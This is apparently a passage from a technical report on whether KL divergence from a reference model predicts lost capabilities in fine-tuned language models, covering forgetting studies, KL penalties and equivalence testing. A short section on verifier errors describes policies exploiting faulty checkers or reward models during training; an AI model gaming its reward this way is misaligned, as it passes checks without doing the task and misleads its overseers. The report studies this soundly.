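The strongest evidence that KL divergence predicts loss of general capability comes from *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025), which studies forgetting, the loss of earlier abilities when a model learns a new task. The researchers trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct, an open model with 3 billion parameters, separately on mathematics problems, chemistry questions and the use of software tools. For each task they trained dozens of models with different settings, some by supervised fine-tuning on correct answers and others by GRPO with a reward for success and no KL penalty.

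They then tested the models on six unrelated benchmarks:

- **HellaSwag and Winogrande** test common sense.
- **MMLU** contains exam questions from many subjects.
- **TruthfulQA** asks questions that invite common misconceptions.
- **IFEval** checks whether a model follows explicit instructions.
- **HumanEval** tests programming.

Reinforcement learning barely changed performance on these benchmarks. Supervised fine-tuning lowered it, usually most in the models that did best on the new task. The two methods differed in a similar way when a 7-billion-parameter robot model learned to pick up a can.

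To look for the cause, Shenfeld and colleagues built a much smaller experiment that they could repeat hundreds of times. They first trained a small network to classify pictures of clothing and label handwritten digits, then trained it further on the digits alone and measured how much worse it became at classifying clothing. For the digits, any label of the right parity counted as correct, so a picture of a 6 could be labelled 0, 2, 4, 6 or 8. The digit task therefore has many solutions with perfect accuracy, just as a prompt can have many good responses.

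A curve based only on forward KL measured on the digits explained 96% of the variation in how much the network forgot about clothing (R² = 0.96). The same curve fitted both reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning. The table compares forward KL with other possible predictors.

| Predictor | R² in the digit experiment |
|---|---|
| Forward KL | 0.96 |
| Reverse KL | 0.93 |
| Total variation distance | 0.80 |
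| Change in the parameters (three measures) | 0.34 to 0.58 |
| Change in internal activations (two measures) | 0.52 to 0.55 |

For the language models, R² was 0.71. Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the weaker fit to noise in their estimates of KL divergence and accuracy.

The researchers also varied the divergence deliberately, because a good fit doesn't prove that it matters in itself. Suppose the network, before the extra training, gives each of the five even labels a probability of 0.18 for a picture of an even digit and splits the remaining 0.10 among the odd labels. Three ways of labelling even digits all lead to perfect accuracy, but with very different divergences from these starting probabilities.

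| Labels used for even digits | Reverse KL (nats) |
|---|---|
| Always 0 | 1.71 |
| 0 or 4, half the time each | 1.02 |
| All five even labels equally | 0.11 |

The third row shows the results for what the paper calls the oracle, the always-correct set of labels that stays closest to the original network. Supervised fine-tuning on oracle labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. In another test, supervised fine-tuning on the outputs of a network trained by reinforcement learning matched that network's results on both tasks. Both results suggest that forgetting depends on a model's final distribution, regardless of which algorithm produced it.

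### What RL's Razor does not cover

The paper's main predictor is forward KL on the prompts of the new task, while RLHF systems usually record reverse KL. Reverse KL did nearly as well in the digit experiment, but the paper does not report a separate fit for it in language models.

None of the runs used human preferences. The closest test used SimPO, a relative of DPO that trains on stored pairs of responses without a reference model. On the chemistry task, SimPO caused about as much forgetting as supervised fine-tuning and ended at a similarly large KL divergence. A version of reinforcement learning that used only correct responses behaved like GRPO. Shenfeld and colleagues conclude that the important difference is on-policy training, in which the policy learns from responses it has just generated. DPO on a fixed dataset is not on-policy, so the reassuring results for reinforcement learning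 may not apply to it.

The language-model fit also combines both training methods. GRPO runs had low KL divergence and little forgetting, and supervised runs had more of both. A predictor that only separated the two methods would therefore fit fairly well. Using KL divergence to rank similarly trained models by how much they forget would be a harder test.

*Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026), a later paper, supports the relation within a single kind of training. It fine-tuned several models on school mathematics with settings from mild to aggressive. The models' safety and helpfulness rewards fell as KL divergence from the starting model grew, and helpfulness dropped consistently once the divergence reached about 0.3 nats per token. That is very large, equal to 60 nats over a 200-token response. Larger models lost less, whereas Shenfeld and colleagues found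 the same trade-off between new and old abilities at 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters.

### Why on-policy training forgets less

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026), in *Retaining by Doing*, trained Llama and Qwen models of up to 8 billion parameters on instruction following, exam questions or an arithmetic puzzle called Countdown. They also found that reinforcement learning caused less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning.

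A simulation offers an explanation of why reinforcement learning can forget less than supervised fine-tuning. In it, a model's distribution has two peaks, one for old knowledge and one for the new task. Supervised fine-tuning penalises the model for giving too little probability to any part of the target data, so the model spreads out to cover the target and takes probability from the old peak. Reinforcement learning adjusts responses that the model already produces, so it can move the second peak to the target and leave the first largely unchanged. When both methods had increased their coverage of the new target by 90%, the supervised model had lost 12% of its overlap with the old peak. When the distribution had only one peak, supervised fine-tuning forgot less, because the model could learn the new task only by moving away from the old one. Reinforcement learning also began to forget when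 the target was far from where the model started.

In the real models, removing the KL penalty from GRPO made little difference to how well old abilities were preserved, except in Llama models trained on instruction following. Lambert notes in *Lecture 10* that many recipes for training reasoning models now omit the penalty. Supervised fine-tuning caused much less forgetting when the policy generated new training responses at the start of each pass through the data. Using responses generated only once, by the original model, did not have this effect.

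Chen, Razin and colleagues then directly tested the relation between forward KL and forgetting. The table gives the KL divergence on the training task, then the average accuracy loss on other tasks, in percentage points.

| Model and training task | Supervised, own responses | Supervised, larger model's responses | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B, instructions | 52.4; 6.9 | 61.1; 26.2 | 2.6; 1.6 |
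| Llama 1B, exam questions | 39.3; 34.6 | 48.4; 28.9 | 4.1; 0.3 |
| Llama 1B, Countdown | 796.7; 25.3 | 1,254.7; 24.2 | 70.6; −0.6 |
| Qwen 1.5B, instructions | 25.0; 3.0 | 47.8; 6.2 | 1.5; 0.6 |
| Qwen 1.5B, exam questions | 3.0; 14.0 | 9.2; 11.9 | 0.4; 0.5 |
| Qwen 1.5B, Countdown | 896.1; 19.5 | 846.6; 29.5 | 34.9; 0.9 |

GRPO has the lowest divergence and loses the least accuracy in every row, as RL's Razor predicts. But between the two supervised methods, the one with the higher divergence loses more accuracy in only two of the six rows. The correlation between divergence and accuracy loss across all 18 results is 0.52.

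The table also rules out a single safe limit on KL divergence. A Llama model trained by GRPO on Countdown lost nothing at a KL divergence of 70.6, while a Qwen model trained on exam questions lost 14 points at 3.0. These figures come from only 100 examples each, so sampling noise may explain some of the irregularity in the table, but it is unlikely to explain a difference that large.

### A dataset on which the relation reversed

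Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal (2026), in *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities*, trained two models on each of two sets of new documents, using six methods. KUP contains 5,000 invented news articles that contradict the models' existing knowledge, and BioASQ contains 3,226 biomedical documents. They tested whether higher KL divergence on the training data accompanied greater losses in instruction following (IFEval) and mathematics (MATH).

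| Model | Training documents | Correlation with loss on IFEval | Correlation with loss on MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | KUP | 0.22 | 0.54 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | KUP | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | BioASQ | −0.54 | 0.39 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | BioASQ | −0.55 | −0.40 |

The relation between KL divergence and loss of general capability was weak to moderate on the news articles. On the biomedical documents it was negative in three of four cases, so models further from the original tended to lose less capability.

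These results are weak evidence in either direction. Each correlation is based on only six models, so it would have to be above 0.81 or below −0.81 to be statistically significant at the 5% level, and none is. The researchers also measured the divergence on training documents rather than on responses sampled from the original model, so their measure is not quite the one Shenfeld and colleagues used. Still, an evaluator who compared a few models by KL divergence on BioASQ could easily have chosen the wrong one.

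A single KL figure also cannot distinguish the abilities a model lost from those it kept or improved. In the same study, ordinary fine-tuning on the news articles cut the Qwen 2.5 7B model's score on MATH from 49.9% to 24.5%, but barely changed its score on Big-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning tasks (53.7% to 52.3%). A newer model, Qwen3-8B, improved on Big-Bench Hard by 6.5 points after the same training. Instruction following, mathematics and programming suffered most, and these skills had also gained most in the models' own post-training.

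A KL penalty did not reliably prevent the losses. After training on the news articles, Qwen 2.5 3B scored 23.9% on MATH without the penalty and 36.2% with it, close to its original 37.2%. The penalty recovered only 3 of the 25 points the 7B model had lost, and it left Llama's instruction following 3 points worse than fine-tuning without a penalty did.

### Measuring the divergence on old tasks

The limit of √(KL/2) suggests measuring KL divergence on prompts from an old task to find out whether a model can still do that task. Luo and colleagues argue for this, pointing out that the usual penalty covers only prompts from the current task. Their version of the limit uses KL(old model || new model), averaged over the old model's replies to old prompts. In this report's terms, that is forward KL with the old model as the reference.

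They trained models that read both images and text on five tasks in turn, including medical questions, navigation and financial charts. Reinforcement learning did cause forgetting here. With plain GRPO, the 4-billion-parameter model averaged 59.3% across the five tasks when tested on each immediately after learning it, but 48.5% when tested on all five at the end. Its average on 11 outside benchmarks fell from 59.5% to 53.1%. Changes on individual benchmarks again varied widely, from a gain of 8 points on one mathematics test to a loss of 21 points on questions about real-world scenes.

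Luo and colleagues report that a KL penalty on new-task prompts did not consistently improve final accuracy across three model sizes, though at 4 billion parameters it raised the final average to 52.2%. Their own method, which limits changes to the parameters that moved most during earlier tasks, reached 67.3%. It also kept KL divergence on old-task prompts well below that of a competing method, as their theory would suggest. Divergence on old-task prompts has a mathematical connection to capability losses that divergence on new-task prompts lacks, but a comparison of two methods does not establish how well it predicts those losses in general.

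KL divergence may still predict loss of general capability even when a KL penalty fails to prevent it. Shenfeld and colleagues trained their language models without a penalty and measured the divergence afterwards. A penalty may be too weak to change the final divergence much, or it may reduce changes to the model that were harmless. The penalty experiments mainly show that developers can't assume a larger β will protect other abilities.

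Other work suggests that forgetting has causes that comparing outputs on one task does not capture. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) examined circuits, the groups of internal components that carry out a particular computation. When the same Qwen 3B model learned to answer science questions, supervised fine-tuning damaged its existing circuits more than reinforcement learning did. *Simple Recipe Works* (2026) found that on-policy training prevented forgetting in robot models only when combined with extensive pretraining and a method that trains just a small set of added parameters.

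### The InstructGPT result

In 2022, OpenAI found that the KL penalty did not stop InstructGPT from getting worse on several public tests during RLHF, as the first section described. Ouyang and colleagues tried two remedies and checked them on SQuADv2, which tests reading comprehension, and DROP, which also requires simple numerical reasoning.

The first remedy, a larger KL coefficient, substantially reduced the reward on held-out prompts, and performance on the two tests never fully recovered at any value tried. One possible reason is that the penalty held the policy close to the supervised fine-tuned model, which may itself have lost some of GPT-3's ability. But using GPT-3 as the reference model gave similar results.

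The second remedy was to mix ordinary pretraining text into the reinforcement learning. The objective became

expected reward − β × KL(policy || reference) + γ × average log-probability of pretraining text

where γ sets the weight of the new term. At a suitable γ, the losses on both tests disappeared with very little reduction in reward. The remedy was less complete in the final models. They improved on all the affected tests and passed GPT-3 on HellaSwag, but still trailed it on SQuADv2, DROP and translation. The amount of pretraining text that OpenAI chose also doubled the training time.

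The added term is closely related to a KL penalty. The average log-probability that a model gives to a body of text equals a constant minus KL(text || model), where "text" is the distribution the text came from. Raising this average therefore reduces forward KL on a broad sample of writing, while the ordinary penalty limits reverse KL on customers' prompts. The two remedies differ in both the direction of the divergence and the text on which it is measured, and the experiment doesn't separate these effects. Pretraining text may also help just by training the model further.

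### Which prompts and which direction

To predict whether a model has lost an ability, an evaluator should measure KL divergence on prompts that require that ability, even if preference training did not use them. The limit on score changes applies only to divergence measured on those prompts. Divergence on the preference prompts is a much less certain predictor. It clearly distinguished models trained on-policy from models trained with supervision, but it did not reliably rank models trained by similar methods.

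Forward KL is better than reverse KL for detecting lost capabilities because it averages over the reference model's outputs. Suppose the reference model solves a certain kind of hard problem 20% of the time. After preference training, the policy solves it 0.2% of the time, and the relative probabilities of its wrong answers are unchanged. The forward KL is 0.74 nats and the reverse KL is 0.21 nats. If the policy never solved the problem, forward KL would be infinite, but reverse KL would rise only to 0.22 nats. For an ability that the reference model shows 5% of the time, reverse KL could be as low as 0.05 nats even if the policy lost the ability completely.

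A suitable measurement has four steps:

1. Collect a few hundred prompts for each ability that matters, such as arithmetic, programming, translation and reading comprehension.
2. Generate responses from the reference model once and store them. Every checkpoint can then be scored on the same responses, which reverse KL does not allow.
3. Compute forward KL on these responses with exact token-level sums.
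4. Report the average for each group of prompts separately, along with the highest values within it.

The results are most useful for comparing checkpoints of the same model on the same prompts, since the Countdown and exam-question figures show that a value on one task is a poor guide to another. If the divergence between two checkpoints triples on translation prompts but hardly changes on the other groups, translation is the first ability to test.

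A KL divergence below 0.02 nats for the whole response guarantees that accuracy changes by less than 10 percentage points. A higher value does not establish a loss, because the policy may be giving the same correct answers in different words, so the evaluator has to check the answers.

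## When a large distance from the reference model is acceptable

Training that adds an ability has to change how a model responds, so a large KL divergence on the training tasks may be a sign of success. Some developers of reasoning models, which write out long reasoning before they answer, therefore train with little or no KL penalty. How much a large divergence matters depends on which reference model is used and on whether the model also does better on new problems.

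### Choosing the reference model

The same policy can be close to one reference model and far from another. Suppose 95% of a policy's responses answer the user's question and the rest only continue with more questions, as pretrained models tend to do. The table treats these as the only two responses.

| Reference model | Share that answer the question | Policy's reverse KL (nats) | What the figure covers |
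|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | 10% | 1.99 | All later training |
| Supervised fine-tuned model | 90% | 0.017 | Preference training |
| Last release | 94% | 0.0009 | Changes that existing users would meet |
| Best earlier checkpoint | 96% | 0.0012 | Movement since the best measured result |

In this example, a paper that uses the fine-tuned model as its reference reports about a hundredth of the divergence it would report for the same policy if it used the pretrained model.

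RLHF usually uses the fine-tuned model as the reference. This makes sense when the concern is an unreliable reward model, because the reward model typically learned from responses like those of the fine-tuned model. *Beyond Normalization* (2026), a paper on training with checkable answers, uses the pretrained base model instead. An evaluator who wants to know what a model has lost since pretraining also needs the base model as the reference, while a company replacing a product needs the last release.

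### Why a new ability requires distance

A policy can't become much more accurate without moving. If the reference model solves a problem in 1% of attempts and the policy solves it in 90%, the reverse KL is at least

0.9 × log(0.90/0.01) + 0.1 × log(0.10/0.99) = 3.8 nats

This is the divergence of a policy that changes only the share of correct responses. For a problem that the reference model solves once in a million attempts, the minimum is 12.1 nats. The actual divergence can be much higher, because a policy that learns to check its work also writes longer and different text.

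A KL penalty limits the policy's accuracy most on problems the reference model rarely solves. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the best policy multiplies the reference model's odds of being correct by exp(1/β). At β = 0.1, that factor is about 22,000. If the reference model solves a problem 1% of the time, the best policy solves it 99.6% of the time. If the reference model solves it once in a million attempts, the best policy solves it only 2.2% of the time.

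The older reason for the penalty, that reward models make mistakes, is weaker when a program can check the answer. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) describes such rewards as reliable and not directly manipulable by the policy. But the checks can still be wrong, for instance when a program passes every test case without solving the general problem. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) points out that a KL penalty limits how much a policy changes but not in which direction. If the reference model exploits an error in 1% of its responses, a policy at 0.02 nats can do so in at most 3.6%, and one at 0.5 nats in at most 22%. At 4.6 nats, a policy could do so in every response. A policy that has moved far enough to learn something hard can usually exploit the checker too, so someone has to read its responses or check them another way.

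### What developers do

*DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, describes a training system that removes the KL penalty. It trained Qwen2.5-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, on mathematics problems with integer answers, which a program can check easily. The model's score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from near 0% to 50%. The paper argues that the penalty is unnecessary because a model learning long reasoning can move far from its starting point. This explains why a penalty would hinder training, but not why the movement is harmless. The paper also didn't test the removal separately, and it attributes the rise from 30% to 50% to five other changes.

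DAPO does limit single updates. It stops rewarding an increase in a token's probability once the probability reaches 1.28 times its value when the policy generated the batch. These increases compound across batches, so a token's probability can rise from 1% to 90% in 19 batches. The limit stabilizes training but does not bound the distance from the initial model.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports a KL coefficient of 0.001 for DeepSeek's reasoning models. This isn't directly comparable with the β in the example above, because the algorithm used, GRPO, rescales rewards within each group of responses. The developers also replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps. One of the models, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on AIME 2024. DeepSeek was more cautious where no program could check the answer. It used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700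 steps in R1's final stage of reinforcement learning, because longer training on them could lead the policy to exploit the reward model.

In 2026, developers still differ in how they use the KL penalty, sometimes for practical reasons. *Aryabhata 2* (2026), a technical report on a model for science and mathematics, says that the model's developers used no KL penalty because the policy and a reference model would not both fit in the memory of their two GPUs. *Listwise Policy Optimization* (2026) sets β to 0 and cites recent work as precedent. In *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) find little consensus among the recipes for leading open models. They list DeepSeek's models and Kimi K1.5 and K2 among those that update the reference during training, and DAPO and Olmo among those that omit the penalty.

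Removing a KL term can also destabilise training for reasons unrelated to the original model. In *Target Policy Optimization* (2026), GRPO without the term made more errors as training went on when the reward was sparse and came only at the end. Those models were trained from scratch, and the term measured divergence from the recent copy that had generated the training batch. A KL penalty reported in a paper may therefore not measure distance from the original model.

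### Rising reward and falling test scores

Training without a KL penalty can go wrong even if the checker makes no mistakes. In *ARMOR*, Huang, Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, with the DAPO algorithm and tested it on AIME 2024 with 32 responses to each problem. The training reward, which depended on whether answers were correct, kept rising, but the AIME score reached 37% at step 140 and then fell.

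The researchers returned to the best checkpoint, made it the reference model and continued training with different penalties.

| KL coefficient | AIME 2024 score after the restart |
|---|---|
| 0 | Fell immediately |
| 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1 | Improved briefly, then fell |
| 1.0 | Stayed stable but stopped improving |

Performance deteriorated rapidly when the original base model was the reference, which supports the complaint about weak references. But none of the penalties on the best checkpoint gave lasting improvement either.

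After 100 more steps, Huang, Wu and colleagues measured the divergence in both directions. Larger penalty coefficients reduced reverse KL drastically, while forward KL fell much more slowly. They attribute this to the fact that reverse KL hardly penalises a policy for dropping responses that the reference model often gives. The policy can therefore settle on a few shortcuts that work on the training problems and abandon methods that work more widely. At a coefficient of 1.0, the penalty suppresses both useful and harmful changes.

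The measurements fit this explanation but don't prove it. The main runs used the k3 estimator in the loss. Its gradient is that of a forward KL at each token, so the penalty already discouraged the policy from dropping some of the reference model's choices. Runs with k2, which gives the reverse KL gradient, showed the same rise and fall in AIME scores, so the direction of the penalty may matter less than the authors suggest. Overfitting is another possible cause. At 512 prompts per step, 140 steps make about four passes through the 17,000 training problems, and a policy can improve on familiar problems without getting better at new ones.

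Their own method drops the penalty, adds one correct response from the reference model to each group of training responses, and changes the training objective to account for the mixture. The AIME 2024 score rose to 43%, and the score on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, rose from 38% to 42%. The researchers chose checkpoints by their AIME 2024 scores, which may have inflated the 43%, but the AIME 2025 score also rose, from 15% to 18%. With a different base algorithm, the gain in mathematics was smaller, and the GPQA score fell by nearly 2 points.

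### Measuring distance only among correct responses

Ordinary KL divergence counts a move from wrong answers to right ones as distance. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes a measure that leaves this out, called correctness-conditioned KL, or CoKL. It starts by splitting forward KL into three parts. If the reference model is correct with probability q, then

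forward KL = divergence due to the change in accuracy + q × divergence among correct responses + (1 − q) × divergence among wrong responses

CoKL keeps only the divergence among correct responses, without the factor q. In the example below, methods A and B both lead to a correct answer, and the two policies are equally accurate.

| | Method A | Method B | Wrong answer | Forward KL (nats) | CoKL (nats) |
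|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.150 | 0.050 | 0.80 | 0 | 0 |
| Policy that keeps both methods | 0.675 | 0.225 | 0.10 | 1.36 | 0 |
| Policy that almost drops B | 0.899 | 0.001 | 0.10 | 1.59 | 1.14 |

The first policy still uses A three times as often as B, so its CoKL is zero. The second has almost stopped using a method that works. Their forward KLs differ by only 0.23 nats, because most of each comes from the accuracy improvement they share.

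An evaluator can estimate CoKL for each prompt by averaging log(ref(y | x) / π(y | x)) over the reference model's correct responses and adding log(policy's accuracy / reference model's accuracy). This requires a way to check answers and enough samples per prompt to estimate both accuracies. CoKL is undefined for prompts where either model is never correct.

To test CoKL as a penalty, the researchers trained three Qwen3 models on mathematics and then on chat. The scores below are scaled against chat training without a penalty. A mathematics score of 100 means that chat training caused no loss in mathematics, and 0 means that it caused as much loss as training without a penalty. A chat score of 0 means that chat training brought no improvement in chat, and 100 means that it brought as much improvement as training without a penalty.

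| Penalty | 0.6B: mathematics, chat | 1.7B: mathematics, chat | 4B: mathematics, chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full reverse KL | 68, 85 | 26, 102 | −340, 78 |
| Full forward KL | 71, 93 | 73, 98 | 45, 102 |
| CoKL | 72, 101 | 75, 101 | 46, 104 |

CoKL preserved only slightly more mathematical ability than full forward KL, but allowed more improvement in chat. The difference between forward and reverse KL was much larger. With reverse KL, the 4-billion-parameter model lost on average more than four times as much mathematical ability as it did with no penalty.

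CoKL can't replace an accuracy score. If a policy's accuracy fell from 20% to 2% but the policy kept using A three times as often as B, its CoKL would still be zero.

### Resetting the reference model

The other fix keeps the full KL divergence but measures it from a newer model. Huang, Jiang and colleagues give a theoretical reason to do this. They construct a case in which the starting model gives the best response at least one time in six. Simple reinforcement learning first drives that response's probability almost to zero, even as expected reward keeps rising. They call this coverage collapse, and recovering from it takes exponentially many steps. Penalizing divergence from the starting model doesn't prevent the collapse, because a penalty weak enough to permit nearly the highest reward is too weak to stop it.

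They train with a strong KL penalty for a while, make the latest policy the new reference model, and repeat. Each stage allows only a small change, but the changes accumulate. If training solves every stage exactly, the policy after t stages is the best policy for the first reference model with a penalty coefficient of β/t. Five stages at β = 1 therefore produce the same policy as a single stage at β = 0.2.

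The proofs that this works efficiently cover simplified policies in which training adjusts only weights on fixed features. *ARMOR* provides some indirect evidence from real models, although its reference model supplied correct responses instead of a penalty. Replacing the reference every 80 to 160 steps gave better results than keeping it fixed. Replacing it at every step on Qwen3-8B-Base brought fast early gains and then a decline, but freezing the reference after 110 or 180 steps avoided the decline.

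Resets make the KL figures in a training log easy to misread. The table shows a policy through five exact stages at β = 1. The first model answers correctly 10% of the time, and a correct answer earns a reward of 1.

| Stage | Probability of a correct answer | KL from previous stage (nats) | Sum of stage figures | KL from first model (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.23 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
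| 2 | 0.45 | 0.12 | 0.19 | 0.41 |
| 3 | 0.69 | 0.12 | 0.31 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 0.86 | 0.08 | 0.38 | 1.58 |
| 5 | 0.94 | 0.04 | 0.42 | 1.96 |

None of the five stages has a KL divergence above 0.12 nats, and their sum is 0.42, but the final policy is 1.96 nats from the first model. Although the stages' log-ratios add up to the total log-ratio for any single response, their KL divergences don't add up to the total KL, because each stage's is averaged over responses from its own policy, while the total is averaged over responses from the final policy.

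The KL divergence from the first model can grow much faster than the sum of the divergences measured at each stage. If rewards are normally distributed and every stage uses the same β, the divergence from the first model after t stages is t² times the divergence for one stage. DeepSeek-R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps, or 26 stages of 400. If the divergence in each stage of such a run were 0.1 nats, the sum would be 2.6 nats, but the divergence from the first model would be about 68 nats.

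The sum of the KL divergences from each training stage can also overstate the total distance from the first model. A policy that moves from 50% correct to 90% and back has stage divergences of 0.37 and 0.51 nats, yet it ends at zero distance from where it started. To measure the total distance, a developer has to keep a copy of the first model.

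## Testing general capability directly

A policy's distance from its reference model does not show whether it has lost an ability, since it can move far without losing one or lose one while staying close. To find out, an evaluator has to test the model before and after preference training. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines the alignment tax as the score on a general test before training minus the score after it. This measurement can be wrong if a badly chosen test misses a large loss or a faulty scoring program reports one that never happened.

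### A procedure for finding losses

1. **Choose tasks unlike the preference data.** They should differ in subject and in the form of the answer. If the pairs contain long replies to single questions, the tests should include one-word answers, arithmetic, program code and conversations with several turns. Any task that users depend on belongs in the set too.
2. **Set the rules in advance.** Decide how to score each task and how large a change is acceptable.
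3. **Score the starting model.** Use the same questions, sampling settings and scoring program before and after training.
4. **Train with several random seeds.** A seed fixes random choices such as the order of the training pairs, and the size of a loss can vary greatly between seeds.
5. **Score every run and read some of the wrong answers.** This shows whether the model has lost the ability or only changed how it writes the answer.
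6. **Test each task for equivalence,** and report the tasks separately.

An evaluator who has only a finished model can't repeat its training. The other steps still work, but the result applies only to that model, not to the training method.

### Testing for equivalence

Papers often report "no significant difference" between the scores before and after training, but almost any loss can be statistically insignificant if the test is small enough. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly before training and 74 after it. If the two scores are independent, the 95% interval for the change runs from about −18 to +6 points. The interval includes zero, so the difference isn't significant, but the model may have lost 17 points.

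The two one-sided tests procedure (TOST) requires evidence that the change is small. Drug researchers have long used it to show that two versions of a medicine have the same effect. With a margin of ±5 points, the evaluator tests two hypotheses:

- The true change is a loss of 5 points or more.
- The true change is a gain of 5 points or more.

If both tests are significant at the 5% level, the scores are equivalent within 5 points. The quickest way to run both tests is to compute the 90% confidence interval for the change and check whether it lies entirely between −5 and +5. A 90% interval leaves out 5% at each end, matching the 5% level of each test.

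| 90% interval for the change | Conclusion with a margin of ±5 points |
|---|---|
| −2 to +1 | Equivalent |
| −3 to −1 | Equivalent, with a small but real loss |
| −9 to +3 | Inconclusive |
| −12 to −7 | A loss of more than 5 points |

The 100-question test has a 90% interval of −16 to +4, so it is inconclusive.

Giving both models the same questions makes the test more precise, just as using the same preference pairs does when comparing two policies. Suppose that, out of 160 questions, ten right answers become wrong and eight wrong answers become right. The change in accuracy is −1.25 points, with a 90% interval of −5.6 to +3.1, so the model narrowly fails the equivalence test. With the same proportions on 400 questions, the interval is −4.0 to +1.5 and the model passes.

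Choosing the margin requires a judgement about what matters to users. A five-point drop may be unimportant on a task with 60% accuracy, but on a task with 99% accuracy, a five-point margin would let the error rate rise from 1% to almost 6%.

### One task in three

Yuan used this procedure to study a variant of DPO on Qwen3.5-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters. The training set had 549 preference pairs about the reports that companies file with the US financial regulator. In 378 pairs, the preferred response was a long analysis and the rejected one was a shortened version without its figures and dates. In the other 171, the preferred response called the right software tool and the rejected one called the wrong one.

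Yuan trained the model with eight seeds and tested it on three tasks, with 160 questions each. For extraction, the model had to read a passage and return the company's stock symbol, the section and the filing date. For tool calls, it had to write the correct call to a program. For routing, it had to reply with the one of five labels that described a user's request.

| Task | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Change (points) | 90% interval over seeds | 90% interval over questions | Result at ±5 points |
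|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction | 97.5% | 97.0% | −0.55 | −2.07 to +0.98 | −1.80 to +0.86 | Equivalent |
| Tool calls | 98.8% | 95.2% | −3.52 | −4.56 to −2.47 | −5.31 to −1.95 | Equivalence not shown |
| Routing | 93.8% | 63.6% | −30.16 | −35.65 to −24.66 | −34.92 to −25.47 | Not equivalent |

The interval over seeds comes from the changes in the eight separate runs. For extraction, their standard deviation is 2.28 points, so the interval extends 1.895 × 2.28/√8 = 1.53 points on each side of the average, where 1.895 is the t-distribution value for eight runs. The interval over questions shows how much the result depends on the particular questions. A task passed only if both intervals and at least seven of the eight changes lay within ±5 points.

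Tool calls failed the test because the interval over questions included losses of more than 5 points. The eight runs agreed closely, but they tended to fail on the same questions. Five of the 160 questions accounted for 28 of the 45 newly wrong answers. A different set of questions could therefore have produced a loss that large, and more seeds would not have removed this uncertainty.

For routing, the loss ranged from 17 to 45 points across runs, so a developer who trained only once could have seen either figure.

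The preference measurements did not reveal these losses. The average reward margin rose to about 7 on the training pairs and was nearly the same on held-out pairs. More than 96% of the margin came from making rejected responses less probable. At the end of training, the average log-ratio per token was about +0.05 for preferred responses and −14.2 for rejected ones. With β = 0.5, the margin was 0.5 × (0.05 + 14.2) ≈ 7.1. The training loss included a term that kept preferred responses probable, so a check for likelihood displacement would also have found nothing wrong.

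Routing accuracy did not fall steadily as the margin grew.

| Average margin | Routing accuracy | Invalid labels | Valid but wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 85.2% | 0.1% | 14.8% |
| 1.09 | 81.6% | 0.7% | 17.7% |
| 3.12 | 58.7% | 19.6% | 21.7% |
| 5.13 | 62.6% | 13.3% | 24.1% |
| 6.73 | 63.6% | 10.6% | 25.8% |

Accuracy had already fallen more than 8 points after 20 training steps, when the margin was only 0.75. Near a margin of 3, the model began to invent labels such as TOTAL_REVENUES_2023_Q2. Later it invented fewer labels but chose the wrong valid label more often. An evaluator who looked only at the total would have seen a slight recovery and missed the increase in wrong valid labels.

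Yuan measured KL divergence only on the correct answers to the extraction questions, where it reached 0.08 nats per token. The model lost no accuracy on extraction, so this figure can't show whether KL divergence would have revealed the loss in routing. The average log-probability of the correct answer fell by 0.15 nats per token for extraction, 1.04 for tool calls and 1.47 for routing. These falls put the tasks in the right order but would have been a poor guide to the size of the accuracy losses. The fall for tool calls was about 70% of the fall for routing, while the loss of accuracy was only about an eighth as large.

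### A scoring error that looked like a collapse

In the extraction task, the model at a margin of about 3 often wrote "1" where the answer key had "Item 1". Exact-match scoring gave it an average accuracy of 0.616, but treating the two forms as the same raised this to 0.988. In one run, 69 of the 72 apparent errors were of this kind.

An equivalence test would not have caught the mistake. It would have shown a large loss with high confidence, because the exact-match scores really were low. Yuan found the problem in a pilot run by reading the answers marked wrong, and fixed the new scoring rule before the main experiment.

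The strict score is still useful for some purposes. If another program will read the output and accepts only "Item 1", then "1" is a failure. The best solution is to report one score for correct content and another for correct format.

### What Yuan's experiment leaves open

The experiment covers one small model, one subject and three tasks with rigid answer formats. The training adjusted only 0.034% of the model's parameters, and the preference pairs were synthetic and easy to tell apart. Training on all parameters with real human preferences could have different effects.

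The experiment also doesn't establish what caused the losses. Yuan suggests that routing suffered most because a one-label answer is least like the long analyses that the training favoured. But extraction kept its accuracy, even though it also calls for a short, fixed format and had no preference pairs of its own. About half of the extraction questions shared a company and section with the filings behind the preference data, which may have helped. The experiment can't show that suppressing rejected responses caused the losses either, because it had no comparison run without the extra loss term.

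The size of the margin also depends on how it is measured. Training used a copy of the base model compressed to 4-bit parameters. When Yuan combined the same trained adjustments with the uncompressed base model, the margin was 2.95 instead of 7.12. A warning threshold such as "stop at a margin of 3" would therefore not carry over between set-ups.

### A larger margin with lower logic scores

*The Viscosity of Logic* (Pollanen, 2026) compared margins with ability across whole training runs. It trained three 7-billion-parameter models with DPO, using 13 values of β from 0.0005 to 0.1, then scored them on short questions about logic, arithmetic and other skills. The score was the average log-probability per token of a right answer minus that of a wrong one, so it was positive when the right answer had the higher average.

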